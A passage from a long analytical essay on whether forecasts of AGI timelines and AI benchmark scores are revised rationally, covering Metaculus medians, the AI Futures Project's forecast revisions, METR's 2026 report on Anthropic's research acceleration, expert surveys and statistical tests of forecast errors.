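To find that hint, the author fitted a line relating each question's correlation to the number of predictions it had received, used the line to estimate the correlation for a very popular question, and repeated this for changes over two days and longer. The resulting correlation was about 0.1, so a rise of five percentage points would predict a further rise of half a point. The author admitted to torturing the data to get even this, and still wasn't convinced that the momentum existed.

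The AGI questions are among the site's most popular, so one would look for it there. But most of those 1,000 questions were probably about ordinary events with a deadline, and a test of daily changes is bad at detecting slow drift. A median that falls 5.5 years per year moves only 5.5 days per day, which random jitter can easily hide when the middle half of the forecast covers more than a decade.

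### New dates without new beliefs

Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight in the community median, so some changes in the community's date come from the way it is calculated. As a rule of thumb, the median on a question with n forecasters can change substantially only after about √n new forecasts. For one AGI question with 298 forecasters, that threshold was about 18, and the median went from 2043 to 2039 in a week when nearly that many new forecasts came in.

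The number of forecasters on the weak question grew from about 20 at the start to 747 in 2023, according to The Decoder, and to 1,674 by August 2025, according to Metaculus. The strict question had 1,499 forecasters in the reading taken by February 2025 and 1,741 in the one taken by August 2025. Between those readings, its median moved from April 2030 to July 2032. By the rule of thumb, about 39 new forecasts would have been enough to shift the median, and there were at least 242. The newcomers could therefore have caused the whole revision even if none of the earlier forecasters had moved, but checking this would require the individual forecasts.

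Newcomers may also differ from existing forecasters. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If an impressive new model brings in many enthusiasts, the median will move earlier because the crowd has changed, and a test will record this as a reaction to news.

Other forecasters make a forecast and forget about it. The weighting reduces their influence but doesn't remove it. In late 2024, the weak forecast on Metaculus still had 0.4% of its probability before 27 March 2020, presumably because somebody had been careless or never came back. The forecaster who analysed 1,000 questions admitted to revising slowly, mostly when a question reached the front page, and usually in the direction of the crowd. If many people do this, the median will respond to news in stages, much as a consensus does when only some of its members revise each quarter.

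The criteria have also changed. The older wording of the strict question required an average of 90% on the set of exam questions and at least 75% on every subject. By February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, only the average remained. An easier test should move the date earlier, so this change can't explain why the strict date moved later in 2025, though it could have hidden some of that movement. On the weak question, forecasters may also have changed their reading of the rules without a change in wording. For example, a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. A forecaster who decides that the judges will overlook this has a reason, unrelated to AI progress, to choose an earlier date.

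The allowed range of dates matters less. Both questions allow dates only up to about 2200, and forecasters put only 1% to 2% of their probability on later dates. The cutoff barely affects the median, but it prevents anyone from calculating a mean date from the published figures or running Nordhaus's regressions on them.

Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between a weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* found that the answer was about 26 months, while the weak and strict dates were 57 months apart, even though this question and the strict question used the same definition for the more advanced system. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* quotes a reader puzzled by an earlier and much larger mismatch, when the two dates were 11 years apart but forecasters expected superintelligence about ten months after the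 first AGI. By late October 2025, subtracting the dates gave 68 months, and the direct answer was 33 months. In the latest Metaculus figures, subtracting the dates gives 38 months, and the direct answer is 28.

Someone with consistent beliefs could give answers like these, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely. Weak and strict AGI arrive in 2027 and 2028 in the first, in 2028 and 2040 in the second, and in 2036 and 2037 in the third. The median dates are 2028 and 2037, which are nine years apart, but the median gap is one year because the gap is one year in two of the three futures.

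The questions also have different forecasters. The gap question has 357 and the strict question about 1,900, and people who keep one forecast up to date may neglect the other. If so, the two medians partly reflect the opinions of different groups at different times. The mismatch has shrunk since 2025, mainly because the strict date has moved closer to the weak one. Some of that revision may therefore have come from forecasters on the strict question adopting views that others on the site already held, but we can't distinguish this from a response to new evidence about AI using the medians alone.

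## Timelines revised by named forecasters and expert surveys

Individual forecasters' records avoid a problem with crowd forecasts, which can shift because new people join. The fullest personal records come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, have since listed their past median forecasts, usually with a reason for each change.

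### Which milestone

The group forecasts several milestones, which it set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025):

- An Automated Coder (AC) can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also matches the best human researcher at choosing research directions and interpreting experiments, so it can automate AI research entirely.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work. This is what the group means by AGI.

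In April 2025 the group used a "superhuman coder" milestone instead, which is somewhat more demanding than AC. Lifland's median for it was 2030, and his median for AC in August 2026 was January 2030. In between, he had put AC in 2032, so comparing only the two 2030 figures would make his view look almost unchanged over those 16 months.

The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared 2027, the year it had considered most likely, with its later medians. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so the articles exaggerated the change in the forecasts.

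The table lists each milestone separately. The August dates come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November range covers the whole group.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, AC | Lifland, AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | – | – |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | – | – |
| Dec 2024 – Jan 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | – | – |
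| Apr 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July – Aug 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| Dec 2025 – Jan 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | late 2029 | early or mid 2032 |
| Apr 2026 | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| Aug 2026 | – | – | Nov 2027 | Jan 2030 |
| Nov 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | – | – |

Both forecasters have older figures, but some are for different events. Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure of 2030 was for a "point of no return", and Lifland's 2021 figure of 2060 was for "transformative AI". Kokotajlo's oldest figures also show that a modest change in probability can move a median by decades. Between 2018 and early 2020, he raised his probability of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% to 40%. The group interprets this as his median moving from roughly 2070 to roughly 2050.

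### Seven revisions

Lifland's AGI medians are the longest series here for a single milestone. If a bare year means the middle of that year, as the group assumes, his revisions up to April 2026 were −3, −3, −1, +2, +2, −0.5 and −1.5 years. Five moved the date earlier and two moved it later, and the direction changed twice. In about a third of all runs of seven fair coin tosses, the result switches between heads and tails no more than twice.

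The correlation between each of Lifland's revisions and the one before it is 0.56, which suggests sluggish updating, but it is based on only six pairs and has a standard error of about 0.4. Leaving out the first pair lowers it to 0.34. Even the half-year revision may not be real, because Lifland's "2035" in November 2025 could have meant the start of the year. Kokotajlo's revisions have a correlation of about 0.5, based on four pairs.

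The two records aren't independent either. Lifland thinks he moved his date earlier in mid-2024 partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If forecasters pick up each other's views a little at a time, their medians will drift together even when nothing new has happened in AI.

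Kokotajlo's four revisions from February 2025 to January 2026 all moved his AGI forecast later, the opposite of the drift Yudkowsky mocked. The passing of time probably explains only part of this, since his median moved later by about two and a half years in 11 months.

### News, new models and corrected mistakes

A test of forecast revisions treats them all alike, whatever caused them. In July 2022, Lifland moved his AGI forecast earlier by ten years, to 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In July 2025, he moved it later by two years, partly because the group had corrected errors in its timelines model. He no longer remembers exactly why he made two of his revisions in 2024.

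The group replaced that model in December 2025, and its dates for fully automated coding moved later by three to five years. The AI Futures Project said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The April 2026 revision had mixed causes. Kokotajlo and colleagues added data on three new AI models and switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder must complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

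In August the group added two more ways to predict AC, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. It also changed what it was forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which the group had not made clear before. A forecaster who thinks governments might slow AI down will give an earlier date under that assumption without having learned anything new. The small revision in August is therefore poor evidence of how the group responds to news.

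Revisions that correct a forecaster's own mistakes are hard to judge in a test of rationality. Under Nordhaus's strong efficiency, an error in the forecaster's model counts against them because they could have found it earlier. But a forecaster who knows only that their model may contain errors can't predict the next revision unless errors tend to move the forecast date in one direction.

In April 2025 the model's forecast for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 because he expected unknown problems to make the true date later. The corrections that followed did move in that direction, and he had already allowed for some of them, as the martingale condition requires. He made the same kind of adjustment in December 2025, moving AC from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032. Since then he has revised his forecasts toward earlier dates.

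### The November surprise

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

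Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues used. They calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The group had previously thought reality was behind the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to 75% in July.

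The group's model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. There are good reasons to think this distribution was too narrow, although the speed-up may just have been a rare surprise. A probability calculated within one version of a model leaves out the chance that the version is wrong, and the change of model in December had shown that such an error could move a date by several years.

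In August Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident than the model, because all three ways of predicting AC gave similar dates. Those methods fed into the same model, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in the parts they shared. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the settings. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of AC by January 2030 to 60%.

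After METR's report, the group looked for flaws in its own model but reached no strong conclusion. METR's figure may instead be too high. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. METR itself would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3.

Bayes' rule shows how strong the report had to be. Suppose a forecaster gives a speed-up of at least 1.7 a 4% chance, and thinks a report like METR's is ten times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. After reading it, they should believe in the speed-up with probability

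(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) ≈ 29%.

To raise the probability from 4% to 50%, the report would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up were real as if it were not. So anyone who now takes the speed-up for granted either thinks METR's evidence is very strong or no longer believes the 4%. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

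The change in the AGI forecast was less extreme than the surprise that caused it. In August Lifland had put 10% on AC by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 19% for AC before 2028, and his probability for AGI by then could hardly have been higher. In November he put at least 35% on AGI before 2028. A rational forecaster who starts at 19% will reach 35% at most 54% of the time. The limit is lower if he started below 19% or ended above 35%, but the revision alone doesn't prove he made an error.

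### Late, or too fast?

Some of November's news was already public in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, though less than a doubling, in its public risk report that month. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. An outsider could therefore have known in August that the speed-up was large, but not how large. METR also reviewed that document, and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

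In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that many of the November revisions seemed to make up for an earlier failure to update. He asked what the people making them had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. But he also worried that some people were overreacting, and he put the probability of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks overreaction is the bigger problem. Tadepalli first published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Two and a half weeks after METR's report, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly.

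Much of the dispute concerns a calculation in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR but did not work on the report, reasoned as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If AI doubles overall progress through software alone, software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
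2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement depends on the square root of each. Speeding it up two to three times through labour alone then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour must by now be perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff had reported a twelvefold speed-up in informal polls, and Cotra took the match as support. Tadepalli thinks such a speed-up is too large to believe. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers what share of their colleagues they would give up to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up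 of about 1.3 times in labour and only 1.1 times in overall progress. However, the question doesn't count the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may be benefiting less from AI than Anthropic.

If labour didn't speed up that much, something else must explain the faster progress. Tadepalli suggests computing power for experiments, an explanation METR did not rule out. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling computing power for experiments relative to the trend would speed up overall progress by about 1.24 times.

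Tadepalli's argument about AGI itself doesn't depend on any of these numbers. METR measured progress in AI research, and people with long timelines often accept that AI will automate such research. They doubt that the resulting AI could soon master other kinds of work, where data is harder to collect, and METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds about that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that the tasks AI completes in real work at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than benchmark-based forecasts imply.

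Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Rational revisions can be lopsided, so a large move towards earlier dates is not in itself an error. It is an error if people shorten their timelines after alarming evidence but leave them unchanged after equally strong reassuring evidence. Tadepalli's one example of reassuring evidence is that Google DeepMind, which had seemed to be falling behind, caught up in public models without showing a speed-up like Anthropic's. Testing for this asymmetry would require dated forecasts from the same people after both kinds of evidence.

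### Greenblatt and Cotra

Greenblatt's forecasts suit these tests better than most because they give the probability of full automation of AI research and development by a fixed date, the start of 2029. At the beginning of 2025, Greenblatt put the probability at 25%. In August, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered it to about 15%, because AI had improved quickly that year but without the very large jumps that Greenblatt had thought plausible.

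By March 2026 the figure was back to about 26%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explained that several new models in a row had beaten expectations, and that AI could now complete some software projects that would take a person months or years. The post also gives 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to 2020-era AI, so comparing that 30% with the earlier 15% would exaggerate the increase.

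The probability fell from 25% to 15% and then rose to 26%, so movement was 0.10² + 0.11² ≈ 0.022. Uncertainty rose slightly, since 26% is closer to 50% than 25% is. This resembles overreaction followed by a reversal, but the forecasts would look the same if real news had first lowered the probability and then raised it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls a similar reversal while preparing a video on why experts' timelines had grown longer. Their timelines had shortened again before the video came out.

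Noise may also have contributed. Greenblatt calls the guesses "pretty reflectively unstable" and had moved towards later dates in the week before publishing just by thinking more. If a forecast can change that much without any news, a difference of a few points between two published figures means little.

Cotra's record contains only one revision between forecasts of the same event, so we can't test whether successive revisions are correlated. Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with the human brain, gave a median date of 2050 for transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution). In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. By early 2026 Cotra had a median of early 2030, but for AI that matters more to AI research than all the human researchers do. That is a much narrower achievement, so the change from 2040 to 2030 doesn't count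 as a ten-year revision.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at major AI conferences. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2061, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Most of the people who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2022, so the 13-year shift may partly reflect different respondents rather than researchers changing their minds after ChatGPT.

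The median forecast can change a lot between surveys even if nobody revises their own forecast. Suppose 40 researchers expect AGI in 2040 and 60 expect it in 2060, so the median is 2060. If 30 newcomers who expect 2040 join the field, the next survey will have a median of 2040. The pool of respondents changed in the 2023 survey, which invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two.

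Sampling error in the surveys has the same effect as noise in one person's forecasts. Three surveys give only two revisions, and an unusually sceptical sample in 2022 would distort both.

The wording of the question affects the forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In 2023 the date for machines doing every task was 2047, but the date for all occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. The questions are similar, but the answers are 69 years apart, five times the change in the first date from 2022 to 2023. The second date fell by 48 years over the same period, from 2164. Researchers also gave very different forecasts depending on whether the survey asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. Respondents may not have thought about the question until they saw it, in which case their answers aren't the considered forecasts that a martingale test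 assumes.

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids the sampling problem. The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that does this in 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). A martingale test could use only the questions that LEAP repeats word for word. It should include only the experts who answered both times, because the median can also change when people drop out.

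## Forecasts of benchmark scores and other capabilities

We can calculate the errors in forecasts of benchmark scores once their deadlines pass, which nobody can yet do for forecasts of AGI. We can then check whether forecasters tend to be wrong in one direction and whether they repeat a mistake after seeing it. As in Nordhaus's regressions, an error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means that AI did better than expected.

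### Tests for bias and for repeated errors

The simplest test for bias is to average the errors and compare the average with its standard error. If the forecasts are expected values, the average should be close to zero. But most benchmark forecasts are medians, and even a rational forecaster's median can be too low or too high on average. A better test for medians is to count how often the outcome exceeds the forecast, which should be about half the time.

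If a forecaster gives a whole distribution, the forecasts can be tested in more detail. For each question, the tester finds where the outcome fell in the forecast distribution, as a percentile. If the outcome fell at the 90th percentile, the forecaster gave a 10% chance to anything higher. Over many questions, a good forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near the top, the forecasts were too low. Percentiles also put exam scores, hours and dollars on one scale. With 69 independent questions, the average percentile would have to be about seven points away from 50 to count as bias at the usual 95% level.

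To test for repeated errors, one regresses each error on the one before it:

e(n+1) = a + b × e(n) + noise,

where e(n) is the error in round n. For a rational forecaster who publishes expected values, a and b are both zero, provided that they knew the first error when they made the second forecast.

A contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shows why that condition is needed. In August 2021 he paid for forecasts of the best AI score on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters' estimates were about 13%, 21%, 31% and 52%. The best score had already reached 50.3% by the first deadline, so the forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were all too low. These errors are strongly related, but the forecasters made all their forecasts before seeing any result, so one mistake about the speed of progress affected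 several of them.

Forecast errors that all have the same sign are weak evidence of irrationality. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will progress either quickly or slowly next year, with equal probability, and gives a middling forecast for each of ten benchmarks. Whichever happens, all ten outcomes may fall on the same side of the forecasts, and the forecaster could not have known which side. But if the forecaster makes new forecasts a year later, the first ten errors are public. If the new errors are predictable from the old ones, the forecaster has failed to use available information. Even then, one repetition proves little, since a rational forecaster will be wrong in the same direction both times about half the time.

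### The record since 2021

Steinhardt's forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many subjects, but the score was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Their forecast was about two points too low on a video recognition benchmark and about four points too high on a test of whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

The forecast for MATH was famously too low only because Google published the result of its Minerva model on the day of the deadline, raising the record from about 7% to 50% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI Forecasting Two Years In*). Had the deadline been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The score was still surprisingly high. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong track record, to predict the score in 2026, and the 50.3% that AI reached in 2022 was already around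 the 75th percentile of their forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. In September 2025 it scored the first 38 questions to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

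| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

Experts did better here, but perhaps only because they expect fast progress in their own fields. Climate experts in the same tournament predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

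The Institute's LEAP panel has since produced several more underestimates. Todd joined it in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists' forecasts. Todd reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five, and one lucky solution adds almost seven points.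 Four earlier models had solved one problem each, and two of them had solved the same one. Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, so luck with one or two problems can't explain the whole forecast error.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

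The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Kokotajlo had already cut his own estimate of the doubling time to four months, which would put the horizon at a little over 6 hours by the end of the year. Todd forecast 6 hours, which still seemed on track in October.

### Famous problems in mathematics

AI researchers were furthest off about mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

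AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. AI had arguably met the survey's description earlier. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reports that in May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

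Later forecasts were only slightly closer. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Institute surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas.

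The researchers' forecast date had moved in the wrong direction before the event. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey expected such a problem to take 27 years, or until about 2050. The next round put the date four years later. Partial adjustment doesn't describe this revision, because sluggish forecasters would have moved part of the way towards the right date. However, different people may have answered the two surveys, and four years is a small change in a guess about the 2050s.

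### Forecasts that were right or too fast

AI progress has exceeded some forecasts and fallen short of others. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress from Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved and found no overall bias, because the outcomes were spread about as evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts as they should be. Within categories, it found that the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. An earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions had found weak evidence that the crowd overestimated progress in general.

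These results don't cancel out the underestimates on benchmarks, since opposite biases can average to zero. Some of the other measures also have little to do with AI capabilities. For example, several questions about computing power concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Almost all the questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after.

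A survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest provides better evidence against a general bias. They made their forecasts around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the medians with the scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
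| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Most of the respondents were early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They may have been right to expect fast progress, but news that came out during the survey also helped their forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* found that the median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was below that 24%. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

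The same respondents badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was already about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct starting figure would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

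The heads of AI companies made the opposite mistake. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, so it probably overstates how often company leaders are wrong. Its yes-or-no grades also don't distinguish a forecast that comes true a month late from one that never does. Todd found that what these leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

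Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. They deserve some credit for this, because people who expected explosive growth or mass unemployment were wrong. But a forecast of little change is often right without much insight. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters could not beat either a rule that predicted no change on every question or one that extended the current trend.

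### Twenty misses or one?

Suppose AI scores higher than forecast on all 20 benchmarks in a set. If the forecasts were true medians and their errors were independent, the chance of this would be about one in a million. But if general progress in AI drives all the scores, one surprise about that progress can produce all 20 errors.

A standard formula shows how much the correlation matters. If n errors have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as uncertain as the average of

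n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With 20 errors and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. With a correlation of 0.7 it is 1.4. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because with a correlation of 0.5 the number can never exceed two.

Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey are closely correlated, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying capability. The correlation between forecast errors could be lower, since forecasters can predict part of the general trend. For instance, AI scored below the median forecast on SWE-bench Verified while beating the forecasts on Cybench and OSWorld.

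If we multiply the superforecasters' four probabilities from the 2022 tournament as though the results were independent, we get about one in 32,000, which would count heavily against them. But if the least likely result could happen only along with the other three, the probability of all four would be 2.3%, or one in 43. For the experts, the same two assumptions give one in 500 and one in 12. The superforecasters still look bad at one in 43, but a rational group could be that unlucky.

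Grouping related questions differently can also change the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted categories of predictions to estimate that progress was going at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. When they counted every prediction separately, the mean rose to 75% and the median to 84%. They prefer the grouped figure. But the scenario was too slow in one respect, because it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

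### Why straight lines miss

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. They rise slowly while almost every problem is too hard, then quickly, then slowly again once only the hardest problems remain. A forecaster who extends a straight line will therefore make errors in the same direction on every benchmark at the same stage.

Log-odds straighten the curve. A score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98 and a score of 4% has odds of 4 to 96, so the step from one to the other multiplies the odds by 2.04. From 10%, multiplying the odds by the same amount gives

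(10/90) × 2.04 ≈ 0.227, which is a score of 18.5%.

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 19%, from 50% to 67%, or from 96% to 98%. Todd says he used to think of it as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, which made his forecasts too low.

Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2% and its odds grow fivefold every year. The yearly scores are 2%, 9%, 34%, 72% and 93%. A forecaster who expects each year's gain to equal the previous year's predicts 17% for the third year, 58% for the fourth and 110% for the fifth. The first two forecasts are too low, and the third is too high.

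This forecaster's first two errors are both positive, and anyone who knew about S-curves could have predicted them. Unlike errors caused by a common surprise, a rational forecaster with the same information would have avoided them. The same mistake may also explain a little of the difference in forecast errors between benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. On SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already 71.7%, some forecasters argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and the median forecast was too high. On Cybench, which started at 35%, the median forecast was too low.

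The S-curve can't explain the largest misses, though. When Steinhardt's contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. It rose to 50.3%, an increase more than seven times as large as the forecasters expected in percentage points, and still almost four times as large on the log-odds scale.

The result for FrontierMath is similar. The score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. If the log-odds had kept rising at that rate, the score would have been about 55% in September 2026, not much higher than a straight line would give. The actual score was 94%. A forecaster who also counted the jump from 2% to 24% at the end of 2024 as part of the trend would have forecast a little under 90%. So the choice of scale mattered less than whether the forecaster treated that jump as a one-off.

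### Did forecasters correct themselves?

In July 2022, after the first round's miss was known, Steinhardt published a second round, his own forecasts for June 2023. The actual score on MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the score on MMLU, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. His median forecast for MATH was therefore slightly too high, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents this round as a second underestimate. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did.

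The forecasters on Hypermind, the site that had hosted the original contest, did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU. At one point their median MMLU forecast was 72.5%, which Steinhardt publicly warned was too low because combining two published methods should give 74.2%. He predicted this specific error from information the forecasters could have used, which is stronger evidence of inefficiency than another underestimate alone. However, one reader suggested that some of the forecasts may have been a year old. Hypermind had also limited how wide a distribution people could enter in the first round, which would have made some of the original misses look more extreme.

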